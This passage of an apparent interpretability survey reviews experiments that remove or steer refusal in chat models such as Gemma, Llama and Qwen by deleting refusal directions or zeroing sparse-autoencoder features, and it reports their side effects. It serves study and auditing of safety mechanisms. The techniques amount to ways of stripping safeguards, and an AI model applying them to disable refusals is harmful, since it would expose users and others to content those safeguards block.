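| Loss | Unedited | Direction deleted | Features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Alpaca | 1.88 | 1.93 | 1.83 |
| Gemma, the Pile | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.55 |
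| Llama, Alpaca | 1.79 | 1.78 | 2.17 |
| Llama, the Pile | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.35 |

On the Pile, removing the features raised Llama's loss by 0.89, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual next tokens fell by 59%. Deleting the direction left that mean unchanged. On Alpaca, removing the features lowered the mean by 32%. Removing the features harmed Gemma much less. Its mean fell by 14% on the Pile, compared with 6% for deleting the direction, and its loss on Alpaca fell slightly.

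Yeo's negative scaling also damaged Llama more than the other model, but it raised Llama's loss on the Pile by only 0.12. The setups differ, and even the unedited losses don't match, but the gap is large. As with negative scaling, the damage implies that the features are active on ordinary text, or become active there once others are removed. Features for punctuation would be active on almost any text. Edits to the opening marker could also contribute, since every text starts with it.

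The losses are averages over the feature sets for individual requests, and some sets did far less damage than others. For Llama on the Pile, the standard deviation was 0.39. The paper does not report whether the less damaging sets removed refusal as reliably, and it includes no tests of knowledge or reasoning.

Prakash and colleagues hope that their work will lead to "fine-grained auditing and targeted intervention". The results offer little support for targeted intervention so far. They needed a separate search for each request, with thousands of runs of the model in total, and did not test whether a set of features found for one request also works on others. The harm labels are too unreliable to select features for one category, and in Llama the edit did far more damage than deleting the refusal direction. Auditing is a more realistic use, because it doesn't require the edited model to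 remain useful. An auditor could test whether a model's refusals have a backup by switching off the active refusal features and checking whether the model still refuses. The results for Llama would be hard to interpret, though, unless the auditor left the opening marker unedited.

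## Eleven kinds of refusal and the features they share

So far, refusal has mostly meant turning down a harmful request. Chat models also decline when a user leaves out information they need, asks for something they can't do, such as transcribing a recording, or treats them as people with memories and feelings. If all these refusals rely on the same features, an edit meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests could also stop it from declining tasks it can't do.

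In the 2026 study that described a shared core of refusal features, researchers compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Five come from CoCoNot and cover requests that are humanizing (treating the model as a person), incomplete, indeterminate (having no definite answer), unsupported (asking for something the model can't do) or unsafe. Four come from SorryBench, another collection of requests that models should decline: hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, and advice that calls for a qualified professional. The last two are general harmful requests from WildGuard and a set from XSTest.

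The study's label for the XSTest set, "over-refusal", is misleading. The researchers subtracted the average activation on XSTest's harmless but alarming questions from the average on its unsafe ones, so the direction separates real harm from apparent harm. In a side experiment, they computed a direction from harmless requests that the model had actually refused. This direction was almost perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, but it also varied a lot with the choice of prompts.

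### Many directions, one trade-off

For each kind, the researchers typically computed the direction in the usual way, from 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. New samples of the same kind gave almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96 to 0.99), so the differences between kinds are not just sampling noise.

In Gemma, the directions form two groups. Seven concern safety or content policy, and the average similarity within this group is 0.71. The other four (humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests) concern questions that the model can't properly answer, and their average similarity is 0.64. The average similarity between the groups is 0.42. The most similar pair is hate speech and crime, at 0.92, while the directions for XSTest and incomplete requests are slightly opposed, at −0.06.

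These figures probably overstate how much the kinds of refusal have in common. For every direction except the XSTest one, the subtracted average comes from harmless prompts in the same WildGuard pool. Anything unusual about those prompts therefore appears in ten of the eleven directions, even if it is unrelated to refusal.

The directions might also differ because their prompts cover different subjects. To check, the researchers had a language model label each prompt's subject. The largest subject, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the prompts, and each kind of refusal covered many subjects. They then rewrote the prompts for several kinds so that the subject stayed the same but the reason to decline changed. When they turned unsafe requests into requests for things the model can't do, the new direction made 26 of 50 refusals cite the model's limitations, up from 6. Three other rewrites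 shifted the reasons by only 4 to 7 refusals out of 50, and two had no effect. The directions evidently carry some information about the reason for refusing, but the evidence is weak for most kinds of refusal.

Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma's activations at full strength made it refuse at least 98% of harmful requests and at least 88% of harmless ones. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. With the direction for humanizing requests, Gemma answered that it was an AI without feelings. With the one for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand and asked for context, and with the one for crime, it replied that stealing is wrong. The researchers conclude that all the directions act as a single control for how much the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

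This conclusion is strongest for large pushes, which turn nearly everything into a refusal and leave little room for differences. At a more moderate strength, the directions all produced refusal rates of 91 to 99% on harmful requests, but over-refusal ranged from 38% for three of the four non-safety kinds to 82% for professional advice. The researchers acknowledge that the directions can be told apart at such strengths. Some of the gap may exist only because certain directions take effect at lower strengths than others.

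### Why deleting a direction is less forgiving

An imprecise direction can still cause refusals, because a stronger push makes up for the imprecision. Deletion has no such adjustment. Suppose that refusal depends on a direction d of length one, and that the researchers have found a different direction r, also of length one, whose cosine similarity to d is c. Adding αr moves the activation by αc along d, so doubling α makes up for a c of one half. But if the activation extends a distance a along d, deleting r leaves

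d·h′ = a(1 − c²)

Three quarters of the refusal signal remains when c = 0.5, and about a fifth remains when c = 0.9. So although each of the eleven directions causes refusal when added, deleting one may remove much more refusal than deleting another.

The researchers found such differences when they deleted each direction and tested the models on a pool of requests covering all eleven kinds of refusal. They also tried directions computed from mixtures of kinds.

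| Share of pooled requests no longer refused | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the eleven single-kind directions | 1.3% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Best single-kind direction | 14.1% | 39.8% | 91.8% |
| Best mixed direction | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |
| Best mixed direction, safety requests only | 96.9% | 78.9% | 92.4% |
| Best mixed direction, other requests only | 40.6% | 52.2% | 75.7% |

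Most directions computed from a single kind of prompt removed very little refusal, while the best directions computed from a mix of kinds removed 70 to 87%. This is likely because mixing averages out what is specific to one kind and leaves more of what the kinds share.

Each figure in the table is the best of several attempts, so the mixed directions are less reliable than they appear there. In Qwen 7B, one way of mixing removed between 17% and 64% of refusals across five random draws of prompts, and only a hand-picked set reached 87%. Small changes in the prompts can evidently have a large effect on how well deletion works, even when the resulting directions look similar.

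Llama's figures may also be too high. The researchers chose its test requests because Qwen had refused them, so Llama might have answered some without any edit. That could explain why even its weakest direction appears to remove 14% of refusals.

The XSTest direction, which contrasts unsafe questions with harmless questions that sound similar, was the one single-kind direction that beat every mixture in Qwen 7B. This contrast is close to the obvious fix for a direction that contains too much subject matter, a fix that Petrov, as cited by Young, could not get to work. The XSTest direction was also the best of the eleven in Llama, where it removed 39.8% of refusals, but it removed only 1.3% in Gemma. Whether closely matched prompts help seems to depend on the model.

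### What happened to the safety direction

The study also reports that deleting a safety direction suppresses safety refusals. This seems to contradict the results for Gemma, where the direction from WildGuard's harmful requests removed only 2.5% of refusals in the safety group.

The appendix shows that the two results come from different experiments. In one, the researchers deleted eleven directions, one at a time, and tested the effect of each on the pooled requests. In the other, they deleted a single safety-derived direction and tested its effect on each kind of request separately, using 47 requests per kind, all of which Gemma normally refuses. The main text also prints these Gemma numbers, but the table's caption suggests that they come from eleven different directions, so the two experiments are easy to confuse.

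| Kind of request | Still refused by Gemma after deletion of one safety direction |
|---|---|
| Crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics | 0% |
| XSTest | 4% |
| Professional advice | 6% |
| WildGuard | 11% |
| Unsafe requests from CoCoNot | 15% |
| Incomplete | 34% |
| Humanizing, indeterminate, unsupported | 45% |

So deleting a single direction in Gemma can remove nearly all safety refusals, but averaging over one kind of safety prompt doesn't reliably find that direction. The researchers' choice of layer may be part of the reason. For each model where they report the details, they took all the directions in the pooled test from one layer and one token position, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched more widely. A kind of refusal whose best direction is at another layer or position would do badly in that test.

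The second experiment also shows that a dense edit can be partly selective. Deleting the safety direction removed at least 85% of refusals in every safety category, compared with 55 to 66% in the other four. But it did not separate kinds of harm, since refusals of crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics fell together. Using a more specific direction might not help, because the directions for crime and hate speech are so similar that deleting one would remove about 84% of an activation lying along the other.

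Losing more than half of the other refusals is a real drawback, because the researchers detected refusals with WildGuard's classifier, which counts some requests for clarification as refusals. In one case, someone asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. A model that stops asking such questions has to guess. The classifier is otherwise fairly accurate. On the 401 answers where three people agreed on a label, it matched that label 96.3% of the time, while a search for stock phrases matched it 90.0% of the time.

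### Shared features and specific ones

To find out what the eleven directions have in common, the researchers used SAEs with 16,384 features at an early, a middle and a late layer of Gemma. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on requests of one kind than on harmless ones:

score of feature i = share of requests to decline on which i is active − share of harmless requests on which i is active

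This score doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active or whether it affects the answer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers used the ten highest-scoring features to steer the model and the top 1,000 to measure overlap.

The number of features that appeared in all eleven lists of 1,000 ranged from 591 in the early layer to 421 in the late one. The researchers call these shared features the core of refusal. The remaining features form a tail that appears in only some lists. Yeo and colleagues had found a similar division into common and specific features among refusals of harmful requests alone.

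Very few features in the tail are specific to one kind of harm. Of the 1,000 features for hate speech, only 2 to 6 appeared in no other list, compared with 7 to 19 for crime and 51 to 73 for unsupported requests. If the lists are right, an edit could more easily target refusals of things the model can't do than refusals of hate speech.

The lists may exaggerate the overlap, however. They share far more than the roughly 61 features expected from two random lists of this length, but the overlap doesn't follow the similarity of the directions. In the early layer, the list for crime shares 913 features with the one for hate speech and 912 with the one for humanizing requests, even though the crime direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the hate speech direction and only 0.41 with the humanizing direction. One possible explanation is that far fewer than 1,000 features distinguish each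 kind of request from harmless ones. The rest of each list would then consist of features that hardly differ between the two sets, and these could be largely the same in every list. The shared pool of harmless prompts would further increase the overlap.

GPT-4 described the top ten features for each kind of refusal, based on the prompts that activated them most. The common features concern harmful or illegal content, disinformation, impossible knowledge, and questions that treat the model as a person. More specific ones include threats and ridicule for hate speech, theft and fraud for crime, and drawing or audio transcription for unsupported requests.

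But the description of a feature often depended on which dataset the examples came from. GPT-4 described one feature as concerning malware and the exposure of private information when given examples from SorryBench, but as concerning the translation of attached media when given examples from CoCoNot. Such a feature would be a poor target for a selective edit, because switching it off might affect both kinds of request. The feature may also represent something more general that neither description captures.

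### Rebuilding the directions from features

The researchers next tested whether the top features account for the dense directions. For each prompt, they added up the decoder vectors of the top-ranked features, weighted by their activations:

v = sum over the selected features of fᵢ(h) dᵢ

The average cosine similarity between v and the dense direction for that kind of refusal was between 0.85 and 0.97, so a small part of the dictionary reproduces most of each direction.

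If the kinds share most of their features, their directions must differ in how strongly each feature contributes. The humanizing and XSTest directions, for example, are about 76 degrees apart, and each is about 14 degrees from its rebuilt version (a similarity of 0.97). The two rebuilt versions must therefore be at least 48 degrees apart. Features active in the same proportions could not produce that difference. This fits the researchers' view that each kind of refusal combines much the same features in its own way.

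Steering with the features gave the same trade-off as steering with the dense directions. At the strongest setting, features from the different kinds made Gemma refuse 71 to 100% of harmful requests and 65 to 100% of harmless ones. In Llama, the ranges were 59 to 100% and 81 to 100%. The features for crime did worst, with Llama refusing 59% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones. Random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

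The researchers combined the features into a single direction and added it to the activations on every prompt, whether or not the features were active. This was a dense edit built from features, so the result does not show that feature edits are as blunt as dense ones.

Zeroing the features for one kind of refusal and testing the other ten would be a much more direct test of selectivity. The steering results can't substitute for this test because other features can become active when some are removed, as *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* found. The closest evidence for Gemma 2 9B is Khindkar and Povarova's small experiment, in which zeroing features for one of two kinds of refusal left the other almost intact.

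### The feature that writes the opening words

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, cited earlier, looks more closely at how features produce the wording of a refusal, using refusals to answer factual questions. Of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. Most of these refusals began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Whether these refusals use the same direction as refusals of harmful requests is untested.

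The feature for this opening was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. A feature for apologies was active on 97% of refusals, so a ranking by activity would make it look just as important. But this feature does not produce the apology. When the researcher steered the model strongly along its decoder vector, none of 60 answers began with "Sorry" or a similar word.

Pushing along the opening feature's decoder vector worked much better. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first word switched to a refusal opening every time, but only about 30% of the full answers became refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to decline and then gave an answer anyway. Forcing the first word to be "As", without touching the activations, turned 37% into refusals. The feature seems to choose the opening word, and ordinary next-word prediction seems to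 produce the rest of the answer. A measure of refusal based on the first word, like the one used to rank features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, would have counted all 30 cases as refusals.

The researcher also pushed in the opposite direction, which is closer to removing refusal. At two strengths, 67 to 70% of the refusals became wrong answers, while 97 to 100% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. Random pushes of the same size left nearly all refusals in place at the weaker strength. The edit removed refusals selectively, without damaging what the model knew, but it didn't uncover hidden knowledge. The model had refused because it didn't know the answers, and without the refusal it made them up.

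This is a reason for caution about edits that affect all kinds of refusal at once. Removing a refusal of a harmful request may reveal information the model has, but removing an admission of ignorance mostly produces errors. Scores on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K would hardly change, because the model is supposed to answer every question on them.

The study also shows that the method of finding a direction matters. The usual difference between averages had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the direction that best separated refusals from wrong answers. This difference contained the opening word, but also words about the present, such as "current" and "currently", probably because the model declined only questions about recent events. The decoder vector of the opening feature was 81 degrees from the separating direction, but both could switch the first word. Low similarity to a refusal direction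 is therefore a poor reason to rule out a feature, although the searches in Gemma and Llama used it for that purpose.

These results come mostly from one model with 1.7 billion parameters and an SAE that accounted for only half the variance of the model's activations. Each test group had 30 questions, and of the features, the researcher pushed on only the opening and apology ones. Refusals in Gemma 2 2B were harder to remove. When the researcher pushed against that model's refusal direction at moderate strengths, 26 to 30 of 30 refusals remained.

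### Overlap with sycophancy

An edit that targets refusal could also affect other behavior. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong, is a plausible candidate because a model that gives in to pressure might also give in to a harmful request. Earlier work on dense vectors found a small but consistent negative correlation between sycophancy and refusal, meaning that pushing a model toward sycophancy pushes it slightly away from refusal.

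A 2026 forum post describes a search for features that cause refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. For refusal, the author compared harmful requests with everyday instructions. For sycophancy, the author took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with high confidence and added a sentence claiming that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. The search followed Yeo's combined method and recovered several of the refusal features that Yeo's group had found.

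The refusal and sycophancy sets shared no features at any layer. The refusal features were concentrated around layer 11 of the model's 32 layers and the sycophancy features around layer 18. This suggests that an edit could target one set without directly changing the other.

However, the test for overlap was fairly weak. The author compared features only within a layer. In the layers listed in the post, 23 features passed the threshold for refusal and 31 for sycophancy, but only five layers had both kinds. Each layer's SAE has its own dictionary, so the same concept at layers 11 and 18 would count as two different features. The absence of shared features also doesn't rule out influence from one layer to another. A refusal feature at layer 11 could feed into a sycophancy feature at layer 18, much as harm features feed into refusal features.

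The strongest refusal feature was also more selective than the strongest sycophancy feature. Its activation was about 22 to 24 on harmful requests and at most 3 on harmless ones with similar vocabulary, such as a question about computer viruses and worms. The sycophancy feature responded to the added sentence, but also to mathematical and logical notation in ordinary questions, so suppressing it might affect more than sycophancy. The author had not yet edited either set of features, and planned to start by suppressing sycophancy and checking whether refusal changes.

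## How the choice of autoencoder and feature changes the result

A search for refusal features can find only features the SAE has learned, which depend partly on its training text. Most of the searches in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 used public SAEs trained on base models. If those SAEs have no good refusal feature, a feature edit may fail because of the SAE rather than because of how the model refuses.

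### Web text and chats

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the same middle layer with identical settings, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The two differed only moderately by the usual measures. On chats, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, they explained 74% and 81%, respectively.

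The gap was much larger for refusal. The researchers passed the activations for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests through each SAE and computed the refusal direction again from the reconstructions:

r̂ = mean of ĥ over harmful requests − mean of ĥ over harmless requests

If an SAE captures what separates the two sets, r̂ should match the true difference. The chat SAE came much closer than the web-text SAE, in both angle and length. The researchers then took a limited number of features, those whose average activation differed most between the two sets, and found the combination of their decoder vectors that best fit the true direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to fit it better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

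The most important features in the chat SAE were also easier to understand than those in the web-text SAE. One was active on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Another was active on the same tokens, often when the request involved sexual content. The most important web-text features were active at the ends of the model's own replies and on line breaks in text about chemistry. The web-text feature closest to the refusal direction responded to words such as "bomb", so it seems to represent the mention of harm rather than the decision to refuse.

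Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for an SAE to learn a feature for them. A much larger SAE might learn one, but changing the training text is simpler. The training text also mattered more than which model the activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile.

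To test removal, Kissane and colleagues took the feature in each SAE that best matched the refusal direction and removed its decoder vector from the model's activations at every layer and token. This was directional ablation with the decoder vector in place of the refusal direction, not zero ablation of the feature. On 100 JailbreakBench requests, the feature from the SAE trained on chat data removed more refusal than the one from the SAE trained on web text, and slightly more than the refusal direction itself. The researchers read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but did not measure its general ability. They trained only one SAE on each dataset.

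Yeo and colleagues ran a similar check on Gemma 2 2B. They took the public SAEs for five middle layers and trained them further on the same chat collection. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt refusal direction and the true one rose from 0.86 to 0.98. A similarity of 0.86 leaves 26% of the signal in place and 0.98 leaves 4%, according to the formula for deleting an imprecise direction.

The extra training also helped the SAEs reconstruct activations on the model's own answers. Replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by at least 0.125 with the original SAEs, but by at most 0.036 with the retrained ones. Yeo and colleagues thought this didn't matter because they selected features from the prompts, where the two versions performed similarly. But they also edited those features throughout the answers, and their removal experiments used the original SAEs.

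Matching the SAE to the chat model is not enough to ensure that ablating features removes refusal. Kim and colleagues used an SAE for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, and ablating features from it removed very little refusal. Khindkar and Povarova also used a chat-model SAE but got a more encouraging result, in which each edit mostly spared the other kind of refusal.

### Different features from the same data

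Two SAEs trained on the same text can learn different features because training starts from random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets these values. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs on a much smaller model shared 42%. Many features that appeared in only one run had clear and accurate descriptions, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run.

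The features that affect the model's predictions most seem to be more stable, meaning that they recur across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable features worsened the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to punctuation and fragments of words. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, so the runs apparently divided that region into features in different ways.

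How an SAE splits activations into features can determine whether a selective edit is possible. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures refusal, and the second is positive for fraud and negative for weapons. A fraud request has activation (3, 1) and a weapons request has activation (3, −1). One SAE might learn separate features for refusing fraud and refusing weapons. Another might learn a general refusal feature and a separate feature for each subject. Both SAEs can reconstruct the two activations exactly.

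| SAE | Feature switched off | Fraud request (3, 1) | Weapons request (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per kind of refusal | Refusing fraud | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| General refusing plus subjects | Refusing | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| General refusing plus subjects | Fraud | (3, 0) | (3, −1) |

Although both SAEs are for the same model, only the first allows an edit that stops refusals about fraud without affecting those about weapons. Its encoder detects the combination of refusal and fraud, so the edit does nothing on other requests. The chat SAE's feature for harmful requests that often involve sexual content looks like a feature of this kind. The common and specific features that Yeo's group found look more like those of the second SAE.

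Yeo and colleagues and *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* each relied on one public SAE per layer, which is therefore a weakness. Finding similar features at several layers of Gemma doesn't fully make up for this, because every SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma collection started from the same random seed, as the company's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose.

### Massive activations

Some models produce massive activations, a few values far larger than all the others, often on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction, but many combinations of features do this equally well, so each training run can learn a different one. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. In the five worst-affected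 models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features did not recur in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Massive activations also make SAEs look better than they are. Let w be the share of the variance that lies along the dominant direction. Since SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly,

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

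In Qwen 2.5 7B, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations. SAEs trained on this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. To correct this, Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

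The problem was much milder in Gemma 2 2B, where 87% of the top features recurred without this correction, than in Llama 3.1 8B, where 56% did. In Llama, the features that caused the problem were active almost exclusively on the opening marker. Most of the silent refusal features that *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* found in Llama were also active at that marker. The massive activations there are another reason to distrust those readings, although Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs and did not study refusal. Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker because of its abnormally large activations, which may be one reason their edits damaged Llama less.

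### Labels and effects

A feature that recurs and has a convincing label may still be a poor choice for an edit, because an edit depends on how the feature affects the rest of the model. The label usually comes from the texts on which the feature is most active, so it describes what activates the feature rather than its effects.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give features in Gemma 2 separate input and output scores. They first project a feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary to list the 20 tokens it should promote. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after a neutral opening and measure how much more likely the top token on the list becomes.

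Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly detected patterns in the input, while those in the last third mostly changed the output. One early feature responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model started repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a late feature for hair by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

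*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found the same gap between predicting a behavior and causing it when Qwen3-1.7B refuses factual questions. The feature that produces the refusal's opening word ranked only fourth of seven by how well it separated refusals from wrong answers. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) ran a larger test, using features selected for predicting a model's errors on multiple-choice questions. If a feature influences the answer, steering it more strongly should shift the model's preference further. The shift grew with each increase in strength in 51.8% of the cases tested, compared with 46.6% for random active features.

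Testing a feature at only one strength can mislead, even when the result confirms the feature's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active when the model said it was an AI. Amplifying the feature at high strengths made these disclaimers disappear instead of making them more common, and at an intermediate strength the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher. When the researchers suppressed a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model began to speak as "we". Such disclaimers resemble the refusals that models give when people ask about their feelings, so an edit meant to remove those refusals might replace them with something unexpected.

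Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three features connected with reflective or philosophical answers. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tire intact, but suppressing all three together could fill the same answers with placeholder words. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations equally. The size of the change therefore can't explain this damage, although the random directions did reduce the variety of words by about a third. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on Phi-3 Mini lacked this control.

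These were large pushes applied at every token, closer to clamping than to zero ablation. Still, they suggest that when a refusal edit changes twenty or more features at once, testing each feature by itself may miss damage that appears only when they change together.

### Choosing features by what they do

If labels are unreliable, features can be selected by their effects instead. Arad and colleagues tried this on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering brings a given concept into a model's answers. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Those gains are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement reported in the abstract. On this benchmark, that improvement holds only in comparison with the SAE scores that AxBench's developers had published. Asking for the concept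 in the prompt scored about 1.07. The averages also leave out features that failed the filter, so they don't help someone who needs to edit refusal and finds no suitable feature.

Refusal may be a difficult case for this method. Many of the features Yeo's search selected in Gemma lie in the middle of the network, where few features have a high score of either kind. The selected features may cause refusal by activating later features, without directly promoting any particular word. High output scores are most common in the late layers, but Khindkar and Povarova found that late features for one kind of refusal also affected the other. Selecting for output effects could therefore make a refusal edit stronger but less selective.

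Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, note that SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and that a ranking can put one of them near the top and the others far below. In one test, they kept the 50 highest-ranked features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these mixtures steered the model better than the original top 100. Their method therefore adds features whose vectors are close to those of high-ranking ones.

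The gains were mostly small. When the task was to make Gemma 2 2B's text less toxic, the success rate rose by 0.02 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the ranking the method started from. Liu and colleagues did not test refusal, but splitting could matter there too, because switching off one fragment of a refusal feature might leave the others strong enough to keep the model refusing.

A third method comes closer to refusal. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) records how often each feature is active in harmful and in harmless answers to harmful requests, then chooses features by how much a small change to each would move the overall pattern of activity toward the harmless answers. A feature can rank high even if it is active about equally often in both sets.

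Morise tested the method on jailbreak prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE trained on the chat model. A language model rated the steered answers 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, compared with 4.79 for the next best result. Of the ten most influential features, only four were obviously connected to safety, compliance or refusal. The other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so a search by label would probably have missed them. Morise strengthened safety and did not test removal, but suppressing the same features to remove refusal could have wide side effects because such phrases are common in ordinary conversation.

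The most direct evidence on how feature selection affects refusal removal is still the comparison by Yeo and colleagues, who kept the SAEs and the type of edit the same. Choosing features by their activation differences badly damaged Gemma's arithmetic but lowered Llama's GSM8K score by only 0.9 points, so the harm from a bad choice of features evidently depends on the model.

### Predicting side effects

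Knowing which features will cause side effects before editing any of them would save much trial and error. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models. The predictors included how crowded the space around a feature's decoder vector is, which other features are active with it, and how directly it affects the model's next-token scores. Duan then added each feature to the activations and counted how many later features changed, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

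Duan's predictions worked fairly well in Llama 3.1 8B, where features predicted to be clean disturbed other features 26% less on new text than features predicted to be messy. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was only 4%. The predictions did not identify features with more consistent effects across texts in either model. The best predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on Llama might not work on other models.

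*Look Before You Steer* reports that crowding among decoder vectors partly predicts how strongly a feature must be steered, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.546. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature responded at all. Neither study tested side effects on refusal, and Duan used weak steering on encyclopedia text. These methods could narrow the list of candidate features, but researchers would still need to test the edit itself on over-refusal and on other categories of harm.

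### What a perfect dictionary would not fix

Of the negative results, the weak effect of category-specific features is the most likely to change with a better SAE. The SAEs in that experiment had little training signal for distinguishing refusals of fraud requests from refusals of weapons requests, because such requests are rare in web text. The same problem could explain the puzzling features in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, whose descriptions were mostly unrelated to harm. It could also explain some of the incomplete removal of refusal, since zero ablation leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

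Better features would probably not prevent much of the damage that clamping caused in Phi-3 Mini. Compensation would also remain, since McGrath and colleagues observed it between whole layers without using an SAE. A better SAE might reveal the backup features earlier, but it would not stop them from switching on.

The overlap between kinds of refusal comes partly from the model itself. In Gemma 2 9B, the dense directions for crime and hate speech nearly coincide, and they were computed without an SAE. Even a perfect SAE could not make those directions independent, but it could still allow a selective edit if its encoder detected the subject along with the refusal, as in the first SAE of the example. Later layers might then restore the refusal.

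Refusal may also be too widely distributed for a single feature to control. Ding and colleagues rejected single-feature edits because they consider the refusal signal to be spread across layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that vectors for steering refusal kept most of their effect after the researchers set about 40% of their entries to zero at random, and interprets this as redundancy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if a vector's length is spread evenly over many entries, setting 40% of them to zero leaves a cosine similarity of about √0.6, or 0.77, to the original. Most of the effect could survive for that reason alone.

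There may also be no single correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. A good test of the negative results would repeat Yeo's experiment on separate categories of harm with several SAEs trained on chats, each with a different random seed. If category-specific features still removed little refusal with every SAE, the choice of SAE would be a much less likely explanation for the negative results.

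## Narrower edits of the refusal direction without autoencoders

Deleting the refusal direction does little damage to most models, at least on standard tests, which leaves little for a feature edit to improve on. However, one small model lost almost a third of its score on two of these tests. Several researchers have since reduced the damage without a sparse autoencoder, by deleting the direction in fewer places or by changing the direction itself. Feature edits therefore need to be compared with these narrower edits as well as with the original deletion.

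### What deleting the direction costs

When Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction from the largest model in each of five families, no model lost more than 1.4 points on MMLU or 0.7 on GSM8K. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found similarly small changes in six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model can recognize that an attacker wrote the opening words of its harmful answer, and deleted the refusal direction to see whether this ability depends on it. On 1,000 MMLU questions, five of the six models changed by less than a point. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. (The paper describes this as 2.1% of the original score, but it is 2.1 percentage points, or 2.8% of the score.)

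In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop in performance in Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Its MMLU score fell by 22.4 points to 49.9%, and its GSM8K score by 28.1 points to 58.5%. Its perplexity on the Pile, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, rose by 27%. With the same edit, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2 lost less than two points on either test.

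### Why the cost varies so much

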